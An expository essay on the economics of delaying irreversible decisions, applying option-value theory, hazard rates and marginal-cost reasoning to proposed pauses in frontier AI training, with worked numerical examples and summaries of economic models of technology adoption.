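# The Option Value of Delaying Irreversible Technology Decisions, and How the Cost of a Pause Changes with Its Length

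## Irreversible decisions, delay and pauses in AI training

An irreversible decision is one that nobody can undo later, or can undo only at a much higher cost. The timing of such a decision matters as well as the choice itself, because information about the consequences tends to arrive over time, and only someone who has not yet acted can make full use of it. Environmental economists worked out this logic in the 1970s, largely with dams and other projects in wild places in mind, and investment economists later applied it to factories. Since 2023, people have argued over whether it also applies to artificial intelligence, where the usual proposal is a pause, meaning a temporary halt on training models more capable than existing ones.

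Delaying a decision also postpones its benefits, lets existing dangers continue, and forecloses some options by making them unavailable or no longer worthwhile. Two questions therefore bear on any proposed delay: what it would gain and foreclose, and whether each added month would do more or less harm than the one before.

### "Not yet" and "no"

Suppose a government is deciding whether to dam a river, which would flood a valley. The dam would provide electricity but destroy the valley. If people later came to value the valley more than expected, draining the reservoir would not restore it, because a basin of silt would remain. If the government waits a year, it loses that year's electricity but can still build the dam.

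A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, cannot recall the copies people have downloaded, even if a later test gives an alarming result. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, postponed a release of this kind about a week before it was due. According to Somatirtha's *OpenAI Pulls Brakes on Open-Weight AI Model*, chief executive Sam Altman wanted more time for safety tests and did not know how much would be needed.

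Altman's answer was "not yet", which gives up some of the benefits but keeps the choice open, whereas "no" gives up the benefits permanently. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open option value. An argument can refute one of these answers without refuting the other. Expected value helps explain how. It is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a bet that pays 100 with a probability of one half, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 50.

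*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) first compares launching superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) now with never launching it, counting only the interests of people alive today. Without superintelligence, they have an average of 40 more years to live. With it, they would have about 1,400 if medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching has a probability $x$ of killing everyone at once, launching now gives them a higher life expectancy than never launching whenever $(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$, which means $x$ is below about 97 percent.

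Even when launching now is much better than never launching, a short delay can be better still. If the risk is 50 percent, launching now has an expected value of 700 years of life per person, compared with 40 for never launching. If a year of safety work would lower the risk to 45 percent, launching after that year is worth about 752 years in Bostrom's timing model, which accounts for the ordinary deaths that occur during the wait. Under the same assumptions, waiting a year therefore gains about 52 years per person over launching now.

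A temporary delay can also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who resolves to go in, balks at the cold water, and reasons the same way a minute later. If each new launch date meets the same reluctance, a brief moratorium becomes a permanent ban in practice. Bostrom thinks rivalry between developers would probably prevent this, but a single dominant actor or a world body with wide discretion over timing could postpone the launch indefinitely.

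### Discounting and hazard

Discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. At 3 percent a year, 100 units of benefit a year from now count as about 97 today, and 100 units in ten years count as about 74. In Bostrom's calculations, discounting moves the best launch date later if a successful launch would make life longer but no better. Most of that gain lies centuries away and is heavily discounted, while the risk of dying at the launch is immediate and keeps nearly its full weight. Discounting moves the date earlier only if life after a successful launch would also be much better.

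Many of the costs and benefits of delay are changes in danger. The standard measure of danger over time is the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. In an example from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year. The probability of catastrophe within the year is then $1 - e^{-0.12}$, or about 11 percent. This is slightly below 12 percent because the hazard in later months applies only if no catastrophe has already happened. The gap widens as the cumulative hazard grows, and a cumulative hazard of 1.386 corresponds to a probability of 75 percent.

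A pause in AI training affects two kinds of hazard differently. State hazard builds up with time spent at a given level of technology. For example, an AI model already in use might do something its makers never wanted, and every extra month of use is another opportunity for that. Step hazard comes with each advance to a new level, because nobody yet knows the properties of the stronger model. Gan compares the two to the dangers of a mountain, where a climber runs some risk for every day spent high up and some for every stretch climbed. Climbing more slowly adds days without removing any stretches. A pause prevents step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues.

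In an example with invented numbers, the models now in use have a state hazard of 0.002 a month, and the next model has a step hazard of 0.03. A six-month pause, after which development continues as before, adds 0.012 of state hazard and postpones the step hazard without removing it. If safety research during the pause cuts the step hazard to 0.01, the total falls from 0.03 to 0.022, but if research cuts it only to 0.025, the total rises to 0.037. The pause therefore makes the world safer only if six months of research lowers future hazards by more than 0.012. Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock that also protects every later model, which makes this condition easier to meet than a single step suggests. But nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes.

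### Four things called a pause

People arguing about pausing AI have meant different things by the word "pause". Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate in which the participants all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what a pause was. The meaning is still unclear in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The same essay announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anyone using the word therefore needs to specify who is halting and what continues in the meantime.

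When one company pauses some or all of its training runs, its rivals continue, and usually so does much of its own work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scores on its attempts, for the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold. Smaller training runs and tests went on, and the company said it had not paused all research, all training or its products for customers. A leading company that pauses alone uses up its lead, which is the time a rival would need to reach its current capability. Bostrom sees this as part of the appeal, because such a pause needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up.

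A national rule binds every developer in one country. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes, as a stopgap, that the US government forbid companies to improve their most capable models, including models they use only internally. The government could enforce this by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers. Customers would keep their chatbots and coding tools, and developers abroad would keep training. But this enforcement method would leave no computing power for safety research. Gan therefore distinguishes this rule from a pause that also stops capability improvements but moves the freed computing power to safety research on the dangers of the next step.

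An international halt would also bind rivals. According to Astral Codex Ten, the 2023 debaters came closest to agreeing on a ban by participating governments on models trained with more computing power than some threshold, such as that of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Smaller models would remain legal, and governments outside the agreement would lose access to advanced chips. Bostrom sketches a more modest plan, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle. Under either plan, chips and training methods would continue to improve unless the agreement also restricted work on them. This would create an overhang, a stock of chips and methods that allows faster progress when the halt ends. In June 2026 Anthropic said that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" and warned that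 if only one company stopped, rivals would race ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026). The drawback of an international halt is that it could become permanent. Bostrom thinks this risk is greatest for a tightly enforced global halt, because it leaves no place where development continues.

The remaining kind of pause comes after training, when the developer withholds a finished model from the public or from a particular use. Bostrom favours waiting before general deployment, arguing that researchers learn fastest when they can examine the finished system. Anthropic is experimenting with a narrower wait. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more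 capable. The restriction covers only that use, so the company can meanwhile test the new model and continue the same research with older ones.

The work that continues during a pause can matter more than the pause's length. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, compared Anthropic's two measures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland's median estimate is that the six-week training delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would put off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it for every new model through the period of fastest progress. These figures come from a model of AI progress with wide uncertainty, but they differ because a company can work around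 a late training run more easily than it can do without its best model.

### The cost of one more month

The total cost of a delay is the cost of all its months together. The average cost is the total divided by the number of months, and the marginal cost is what one more month adds. The total cost is convex if each month adds more than the last, and concave if each adds less. The table shows invented costs, in arbitrary units, for two six-month delays.

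| Month | Convex: cost of this month | Convex: total so far | Convex: average | Concave: cost of this month | Concave: total so far | Concave: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 5 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 2.0 | 4 | 15 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 2.5 | 3 | 18 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 3.0 | 2 | 20 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 6 | 21 | 3.5 | 1 | 21 | 3.5 |

After six months, the two delays have the same total and average cost, but the sixth month cost 6 units in one case and 1 in the other. Anyone deciding whether to continue needs the marginal cost, which the average doesn't show. The cost of a delay might be convex because a rival is catching up, or concave because most of the cost comes from stopping at all and each further month adds little.

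A delay should end when its marginal cost exceeds its marginal benefit, which is what one further month adds in knowledge or safety. In Bostrom's model, this means waiting is worthwhile only while the risk of a launch falls by enough to make up for the deaths that occur in the meantime. In the example above, with a starting risk of 50 percent, a year's wait takes away about 16 expected years of life per person, so it is worthwhile if safety work lowers the risk by more than about 1.2 percentage points in that year.

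Suppose that each month of delay brings a benefit of 4 units. Under the convex cost, the first three months are worth having, the fourth breaks even, and the delay should end there. If the benefit is 10 units a month, all six months are worth having, even though the cost keeps rising. If it is half a unit, even the first month costs more than it brings. The costs are identical in all three cases, so knowing that the cost rises is not enough to decide when to end a delay, or whether to start one.

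When the cost of delay is concave, each further month costs less than the one before, so a decision-maker has to compare whole delays rather than single months. With the same benefit of 4 units a month, the first month brings a net loss of 2 units and the second a net loss of 1, so a decision-maker who looked only one month ahead would never begin. But by the end of the sixth month, the delay has brought 24 units of benefit and cost 21. The best choice may well be either no delay or a long one.

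The benefits of delay can also change over time. Bostrom expects safety progress on a finished system to be very fast for some weeks or months, then to slow as researchers run out of tractable problems. Suppose each month of delay costs 3.5 units, and the first three months bring benefits of 8, 4 and 2 units. The delay should end after the second month, even though the monthly cost never rises.

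## What waiting for information is worth

One benefit of a delay is that it can provide information in time to change the decision. Suppose a company can launch a technology but never withdraw it. Launching now brings a benefit of 10 this year and, from next year on, either a gain of 100 or a loss of 80, with equal odds. If the company waits a year, it forgoes the 10 but learns whether launching would bring the gain or the loss. These numbers are invented, and the example gives next year's benefits the same weight as this year's.

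Launching now has an expected value of $10 + 0.5 \times 100 - 0.5 \times 80 = 20$. If the company waits, it will launch only after good news, so waiting is worth $0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 0 = 50$, which is 30 more than launching now. If the company's cost-benefit analysis had compared launching now only with never launching, the values would have been 20 and 0, and the company would have launched.

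### Three meanings of "option value"

Economists use the name "option value" for three different quantities. The oldest comes from Weisbrod's *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods* (1964), which argued that society may be right to subsidise some services that private companies cannot supply at a profit, because people who may never use a hospital or park will still pay something to keep it open. Later economists defined option value in this sense as the most a person would pay for guaranteed access, minus their expected benefit. Suppose someone has an even chance of wanting to visit a park and would gain 20 from the visit, so the expected benefit is 10. If they would pay at most 12 to keep the park open, the option value is 2. If they would pay at most 9, it is −1. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, explains that this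 value depends on people's aversion to risk and can be positive or negative. It gives no reason to delay, because it assumes that nobody learns anything between one decision and the next.

Quasi-option value is the gain from learning before a later decision, given that nobody takes the irreversible step now. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry reached similar results the same year. In the technology example, it is the difference in expected value between two companies that both wait. One learns the outcome before it decides, so it launches only in the good case and has an expected value of $0.5 \times 100 = 50$. The other has to decide next year on today's odds, and it would launch, because the expected value is $0.5 \times 100 - 0.5 \times 80 = 10$. The quasi-option value is therefore $50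 - 10 = 40$, all of it from avoiding a loss of 80 that would otherwise happen half the time.

Real option value is the gain from being able to postpone a decision, compared with having to make it now or never. Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel valued irreversible investments this way in 1986, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized the method in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that must decide now or never would launch, which is worth 20. Being able to postpone raises the value of its choice to 50, so the real option value is 30.

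Write $L$ for the value of launching now, $W$ for the value of waiting and learning, and $U$ for the value of waiting without learning. Then

$$\text{quasi-option value} = W - U = 50 - 10 = 40$$

$$\text{real option value} = \max(L, W) - \max(L, 0) = 50 - 20 = 30$$

If the company learned nothing by postponing, postponement would be worth $U - L$, the gap of −10, because the company would lose this year's benefit. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, describes quasi-option value as the value of learning for someone who postpones, and real option value as the net value of postponing for someone who will learn.

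A positive quasi-option value therefore does not prove that waiting is right. If launching now brought 45 this year instead of 10, it would be worth 55 in total, more than the 50 from waiting. The real option value would be zero. The quasi-option value would still be 40, because it measures how useful the information would be to a company that had waited, even if waiting was a mistake.

The quasi-option value does set the immediate gain needed to justify acting now. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, calculated one for a mountain area in the Mexican state of Jalisco, where a wild relative of corn that regrows every year had been found. Breeders might turn it into a cheaper crop, but developing the land could wipe it out first. In this partly hypothetical case, development had expected future benefits of \$3.111 billion, against \$0.763 billion for preservation, and the option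 value was \$0.328 billion. Development now was justified only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than \$0.328 billion. By the same rule, the technology company should launch now only if this year's benefit is above 40.

### Are the two values the same?

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2000, argued that quasi-option value and real option value are formally equivalent. Equivalence would have let environmental economists use the much larger body of theory that investment economists had built up.

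Fisher subtracted the value of the decision without learning from its value with learning. The value with learning is the larger of launching now and waiting to learn, and the value without it is the larger of launching now and waiting uninformed. Fisher then cancelled several terms as identical, leaving $W - U$, the quasi-option value. This cancellation fails in the technology example because the company waits if it can learn and launches if it can't, so the two values have no terms to cancel. The subtraction gives $50 - 20 = 30$, while Fisher's final formula gives 40.

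The table repeats the example with different chances of the good outcome.

| Chance of gain | Launch now | Wait and learn | Wait without learning | Quasi-option value | Real option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −52 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 30% | −16 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 50% | 20 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| 80% | 74 | 80 | 64 | 16 | 6 |
| 90% | 92 | 90 | 82 | 8 | 0 |

The two values are equal when the odds are so poor that nobody would launch without more information, and they differ once launching now becomes attractive. In *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004) trace the difference to the assumption in quasi-option value that nobody invests in the first period.

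Mensink and Requate pointed out the flaws in Fisher's proof in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* (2003, published in 2005). They split real option value into quasi-option value plus a "pure postponement value", the $U - L$ of −10 above. Their sum works at 50 percent, where $40 - 10 = 30$, and at 80 percent, where $16 - 10 = 6$. At 90 percent it gives −2, but the real option value is zero because a company with the option to postpone doesn't have to use it. Traeger shows that the sum holds only when waiting is best with learning and launching is best in a now-or-never decision, and gives a general formula for the other cases. Fisher's claim is wrong in general, and Fisher conceded this in 2005, according to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015).

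The mistake can change a decision. Suppose launching now brought in 35 this year and was worth 45 in all. A company that compared this 45 with the quasi-option value of 40 would launch, although waiting is worth 50. The comparison leaves out the 10 that the company could expect from launching next year without new information, which Traeger calls the simple option value. The correct test compares 45 with the sum of the two option values, $40 + 10 = 50$. The test is simpler with real option value, since waiting is better whenever that value is positive.

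Even reference works confuse quasi-option value with real option value. The OECD chapter describes quasi-option value as the value of the information that a delay brings, but its formula is the value of waiting minus the value of developing now or of preserving for ever, whichever is greater. For the technology company, this formula gives 30, which is the real option value. Anyone who quotes an option value for a pause in AI training should therefore also give the formula.

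The 2015 finance paper recommends real option value for applied work and finds little use for the alternative. For a pause, though, there is a case for estimating separately how much people would learn during six months without new training runs and what those months would cost, because the evidence for each is different. A net figure of 30 doesn't show whether it came from 40 minus 10 or from 400 minus 370, and the second result would be much easier to overturn.

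Few studies estimate how large these values are in practice, even in environmental economics. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation problems, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, Corrigan and colleagues surveyed only 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, and estimated that the cost of committing now, without another year to learn, was more than 75 percent of what people would pay on average.

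### The threshold for acting now

The technology example leaves out interest, but Dixit and Pindyck's best-known example includes it. A factory costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for 200 now, and from next year it will sell for either 100 or 300 forever, with equal odds. At 10 percent interest, building now is worth 600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth 773, so the real option value is 173. The finance paper puts the quasi-option value at 227, because the project would be worth 545 if the company waited without learning the new price. Waiting without learning therefore costs about 55 compared with building now.

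Discounting can also make waiting a mistake. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal odds. Investing now is worth 1, and waiting is worth 1.5 before discounting. If discounting reduces the value of waiting by more than a third, the decision-maker should invest now, even though waiting would reveal the outcome.

Real decisions are rarely limited to this year or next. In the continuous version of the problem, an owner can pay a fixed cost $I$ at any moment for a project now worth $V$, and $V$ changes at random as news arrives. The interest rate is $r$, and the volatility $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in $V$. The payout rate $\delta$ is a finished project's yearly benefit as a share of its value. An owner who waits misses this payout, so $\delta$ is the cost of waiting, like the 10 that the technology company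 gives up.

Suppose the owner plans to launch when the project's value first reaches a trigger $V^*$. The launch will bring $V^* - I$, but at an unknown date, and perhaps never. One unit to be received at that date is worth $(V/V^*)^b$ today, where $b$ is a number greater than 1. The whole plan is therefore worth

$$(V^* - I)\left(\frac{V}{V^*}\right)^b$$

A higher trigger means a larger gain, but a later and less likely one. The two effects balance where $1/(V^* - I) = b/V^*$, and rearranging gives the threshold:

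$$V^* = \frac{b}{b-1}\, I$$

To find $b$, consider that a claim which pays nothing until the launch must grow at the interest rate on average, or nobody would hold it. The project's own value grows more slowly, at $r - \delta$, because its owner receives the rest of the return as payout. When $V$ grows at that rate with volatility $\sigma$, a claim worth $V^b$ grows on average at the rate on the left of this equation, so $b$ is the positive solution of

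$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 b(b-1) + (r-\delta)b = r$$

With an interest rate of 4 percent, a payout rate of 4 percent and volatility of 20 percent, the equation becomes $0.02\,b(b-1) = 0.04$, so $b = 2$. The owner should wait to launch until the project is worth twice its cost. Suppose it costs 100 and is now worth 100, so launching at once would bring no net gain. A plan to launch when the project's value reaches 150 is worth 22.2 today, a plan to launch at 200 is worth 25, and a plan to launch at 250 is worth 24.

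If the payout rate rises to 8 percent, $b$ is about 3.56 and the threshold falls to about 1.4 times the cost. The next table gives the threshold as a multiple of cost for other values, with the interest rate still at 4 percent.

| Payout rate | Volatility 10% | Volatility 20% | Volatility 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.4 | 3.4 | 6.7 |
| 4% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 8% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

Higher volatility raises the threshold because an owner who waits can gain from good news and avoid the losses from bad news by not launching. A higher payout rate lowers the threshold. As the payout rate approaches zero, the threshold rises without limit, since someone who loses nothing by waiting has no reason ever to stop. In Bostrom's example of a superintelligence launch with a 50 percent risk, waiting a year loses about 16 of 700 expected years of life, which is roughly comparable to a payout rate of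 a little over 2 percent. There is no comparable estimate of volatility, because the threshold formula models news as a steady random flow and nobody has measured such a flow for the dangers of AI.

### A firm's option on general AI

*Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence* (Gries and Naudé, 2022) applies this kind of threshold to a firm trying to build artificial general intelligence rather than AI for narrow tasks. The firm spends a constant amount on research each year. At any time it can sell what it has developed so far, or hold it back and continue the research.

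The model replaces steady fluctuations with sudden jumps of random size at random times. Upward jumps represent breakthroughs, such as the advances in deep learning around 2006, and downward jumps represent backlashes, such as the collapse of AI investment after the 1973 Lighthill report, a critical review of the field in Britain. The firm should launch when its yearly profit would reach $b/(b-1)$ times the level that just covers its accumulated research costs, where $b$ now depends on the frequency and size of the jumps.

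More frequent jumps during the research can hasten or delay the launch, depending on whether breakthroughs outweigh backlashes. The firm also launches sooner if it expects mostly good surprises in the market afterward, and Gries and Naudé note that the product may then still be imperfect and perhaps unsafe. They suggest that governments could counter this incentive by threatening the profits from a launch until the product's quality is satisfactory.

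They also conclude that general AI will take too long and cost too much for most private firms, which would leave it to governments and very large companies such as Google or Alibaba. The model can't support that conclusion, because it contains no estimates of research costs, profits or the frequency of breakthroughs. It also subtracts past research spending from the value of a launch. In the standard formula, $I$ is money that the owner still has and can keep by not investing. Past research spending is gone whether or not the firm launches, so it should not affect the decision. In this model, however, the profit needed for a launch rises in proportion to accumulated spending, which at 4 percent interest is about two and a half times as large after 20 years as after 10.

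The model has two further limits when applied to a halt on AI training. It assumes a single risk-neutral firm that operates forever and maximizes only its own profit, so harm to other people counts only if it costs the firm money, for example through regulation. It also assumes that while the firm waits, it continues its research and keeps the product off the market. This resembles a developer withholding a finished AI system, whereas a halt on training would interrupt the research that is supposed to produce the breakthroughs.

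### What a halt on AI training changes

Borison (2003) complained in *Real Options Analysis* that methods for valuing real options often leave their assumptions unstated, and that the assumptions of different methods can contradict each other. The formulas above assume known probabilities, a single decision-maker, an opportunity that never expires, and information that arrives whether or not anyone launches. All four assumptions are doubtful for a halt on AI training.

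Nobody knows the probability that the next AI model will cause a catastrophe, but in the technology example a decision-maker only needs to be confident about whether it is above or below a threshold. Waiting keeps all of the possible gain and avoids the possible loss, so it is the better choice whenever the probability of the loss, multiplied by its size, exceeds this year's benefit. With a loss of 80 and a benefit of 10, waiting is better if the probability is above one in eight. With a loss of 8,000, the threshold is one in 800. The size of the gain doesn't affect this calculation because the example assumes that the gain will be just as large a year later. If it shrinks in the meantime, say because some of the people who would have benefited have died, the expected shrinkage should be added to the 10.

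The assumption of a single decision-maker is harder to drop. Fujii and Ishikawa (2011), in *Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry and Dixit-Pindyck option values under strategic interactions*, put two players into the same two-period problem and found that the ability to postpone can make them worse off. For example, suppose two companies can launch the technology and this year's benefit is 45. Launching now is worth 55 to the two of them together, and waiting is worth 50. If both launch, each gets 27.5, and if both wait, each gets 25. If only one launches, it takes the whole 45 and bears any loss alone, while its rival joins next year only after good news. If the latecomer captures 80 percent of the gains, the company that launched can expect 15 and the latecomer 40. Each company does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so both wait and together get 5 less than if both had launched. They would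 both have launched if postponement had been impossible, so the real option value for the pair is −5, although it can never be negative for a single decision-maker. If the first to launch captures most of the gains instead, fear of a rival can push both companies to launch before they have learned anything.

The threshold formula also assumes that the owner can wait indefinitely. If the opportunity will disappear at some date, waiting is worth less, and the threshold falls as that date approaches.

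Another simplification is to treat launching as all or nothing. An AI developer can release a model to a few customers first, or train one that is only slightly more capable. Michael Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) found that some results on quasi-option value need modifying when the decision-maker can choose any level of development between none and full.

The most doubtful assumption in the technology example is that a year's wait is certain to reveal the outcome. Suppose it does so only with probability $s$, and otherwise the company learns nothing. Waiting is then worth $50s + 10(1-s)$, or $10 + 40s$, and it beats launching now only if $s$ is above one quarter. Fisher and Hanemann call it a very important assumption that learning does not depend on development. That assumption suited their example of a Mexican grass, because botanists learn the plant's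 uses by studying it and would learn nothing by ploughing up its habitat. But some of the evidence about an AI model comes only from training it and watching people use it. A halt on training cuts off that evidence, which lowers $s$ and the value of waiting.

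## Learning by waiting and learning by using

In the technology example, the company waits a year and learns whether launching would bring a gain of 100 or a loss of 80. This is passive learning, in which information arrives without anyone using the technology, either with time alone or from laboratory research. In active learning, information comes from using the technology, and more use usually produces more information. A regulator can learn from laboratory tests whether a new paint gives off poisonous fumes, but can observe how a new social network affects its users only after people start using it.

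Suppose that only use reveals the danger. Waiting then teaches the company nothing and is worth 10, compared with 20 for launching now, so the option to delay is worth nothing. If the chance of the gain were only 30 percent, launching now would lose 16 on average, and the company would wait. A year later it would have learned nothing and would face the same poor odds. The delay would become permanent, and nobody would ever find out whether the technology was dangerous.

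The case for launching is stronger if the company can withdraw the technology after a year's use has revealed the loss. Launching now is then worth $10 + 0.5 \times 100 = 60$, more than the 50 from waiting under passive learning. If withdrawal works with probability $w$, launching is worth $20 + 40w$, which is better than a fully informative wait only if $w$ is above three quarters.

A company that can't withdraw can still start small. Suppose it launches in a tenth of its market and learns from the first year how the whole market would turn out. The trial brings 1 this year, followed by either the full gain of 100 or a loss of 8, which are equally likely, so it is worth $1 + 0.5 \times 100 - 0.5 \times 8 = 47$. Waiting is worth only 10 if nobody learns from it, so under active learning the main alternative to a full launch is a small launch, not waiting.

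Many decisions involve both kinds of learning. *An irreversible investment problem with a learning-by-doing feature* (2024) describes an investor who gains access to a start-up's board meetings by investing more money, so each irreversible payment also speeds up learning. Even passive learning can depend on someone else's choices. In a model from *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025), an AI company controls how often it publishes signals about performance and safety. It goes quiet before a major release, so outsiders waiting for news would learn least when they most need information.

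### When the prospect of news favours a smaller step

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, asked how the prospect of better information later should change a decision now. In this analysis, the information arrives automatically with time. For an all-or-nothing choice, the prospect of learning never favours the irreversible option.

For choices of degree, the answer depends on the shape of a function. Write $x$ for the first decision, $p$ for the probabilities that the decision-maker will hold after the news, and $J(x, p)$ for the best expected value they can then achieve. Epstein's condition concerns $\partial J / \partial x$, the value of one more unit of $x$:

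- If it is convex in $p$, better information raises the best $x$.
- If it is concave in $p$, better information lowers the best $x$.
- If it is neither, the effect can go either way, depending on the news.

The condition works because better information spreads beliefs further apart without changing their average. This spread raises the average of a convex (upward-curving) function of those beliefs and lowers the average of a concave one.

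One of Epstein's examples is a planner who decides how much farmland to leave unpaved. Suppose that paving a particular hectare this year brings an extra benefit of 2. Next year the hectare will be worth either 6 more as farmland than as road, or 4 less, with equal odds. If the planner will learn nothing more by then, leaving it unpaved is worth 1 on average, which is less than 2, so the planner paves it. If the planner will know next year which case holds, they can wait and pave it only if it is worth more as road. Waiting is then worth $0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times 0 = 3$, so the planner leaves it unpaved this year. The same logic applies to a producer who can order equipment now or, at a higher price, later. The more informative the news it expects, the less it orders now.

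The result can reverse when the first decision also affects how well off the person will be later. Someone deciding how much to save keeps more options open by saving more. But the prospect of better information also makes the saver expect to be better off later, which is a reason to spend more today. In Epstein's model, the prospect of learning increases saving if the saver's relative risk aversion, a standard measure of dislike for risk, is below 1, and reduces saving if it is above 1. The effect is also ambiguous for a firm that buys machines now and hires workers after news about prices. The firm buys fewer machines if workers can easily replace them, but it may buy more if it would need them to expand after good news.

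Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, applied this kind of analysis to a product whose consumption may cause future damage. Expected scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if people's prudence (the strength of their motive to save against risk) is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. If relative risk aversion is constant, it must again be below 1, and economists often assume higher values.

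Researchers disagree about how much these exceptions matter. De Lara (2009), in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"*, notes that Epstein's condition is hard to connect to basic assumptions about preferences. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that it is sufficient but not necessary, so the prospect of learning can favour flexibility even where the condition fails. They regard the real exceptions as special and probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* offers a simpler test, under which learning favours flexibility if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases. An irreversible launch passes this test because information is useless to a company that has already launched.

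### How fast to adopt a technology that may be dangerous

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw that will one day cause a disaster. If the disaster comes, the sectors using the new technology suffer damage in proportion to its capability, and some of them cannot switch back.

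Society learns by watching whether the disaster happens. If the flaw exists with probability $\mu_0$ and would cause a disaster at a hazard rate of $\lambda$ a year, then after $t$ quiet years the probability that it exists has fallen to

$$\mu(t) = \frac{\mu_0 e^{-\lambda t}}{\mu_0 e^{-\lambda t} + 1 - \mu_0}$$

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the technology initially has a 20 percent chance of having a flaw, which would cause a disaster after 20 years on average. If no disaster occurs, the probability of a flaw falls to about 13 percent after 10 years, 8 percent after 20 and 3 percent after 40. A sector should switch to the technology once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster. Sectors with little to lose therefore switch first, and adoption typically starts slowly and then speeds up.

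In the illustration, half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. If the new one improves by 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years, and if it improves by 3.8 percent, almost 60. Faster improvement lengthens full adoption because it makes a disaster more damaging and because a short delay sacrifices less relative to the large benefits still to come. This result holds only when damages are large, and it applies to the later stages of adoption. By the model's formula, the first sector should switch sooner when improvement is faster, after about 9 years rather than 18.

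These long delays depend on the assumption that the disaster arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, so society learns just as much in the years when nobody uses it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification on the grounds that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They also acknowledge that early adoption could speed up learning, which would be a reason to experiment in a few sectors. In their model, as in Gries and Naudé's, the technology keeps improving during the wait, so neither model describes a halt to training.

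Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that learning about harm depends on adoption. A planner chooses how much AI to adopt in each of two periods. Adoption brings a benefit and, if AI is harmful, damage that exceeds the benefit. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this before the second period equals the share adopted in the first, so adopting 30 percent gives a 30 percent chance of discovery and adopting nothing gives none. Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which the chance of discovery does not depend on adoption.

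The table shows the best level of adoption in the first period when full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4. Results in the second period count for 90 percent as much as those in the first, and lab research has a 50 percent chance of finding any harm. The numbers are invented. Some formulas in Gans's January 2024 draft contain algebraic slips, so the table uses the underlying payoffs instead.

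| Probability that AI is harmful | No learning | Lab learning, irreversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Learning from use, reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| 27% | 0% | 0% | 45% | 100% |
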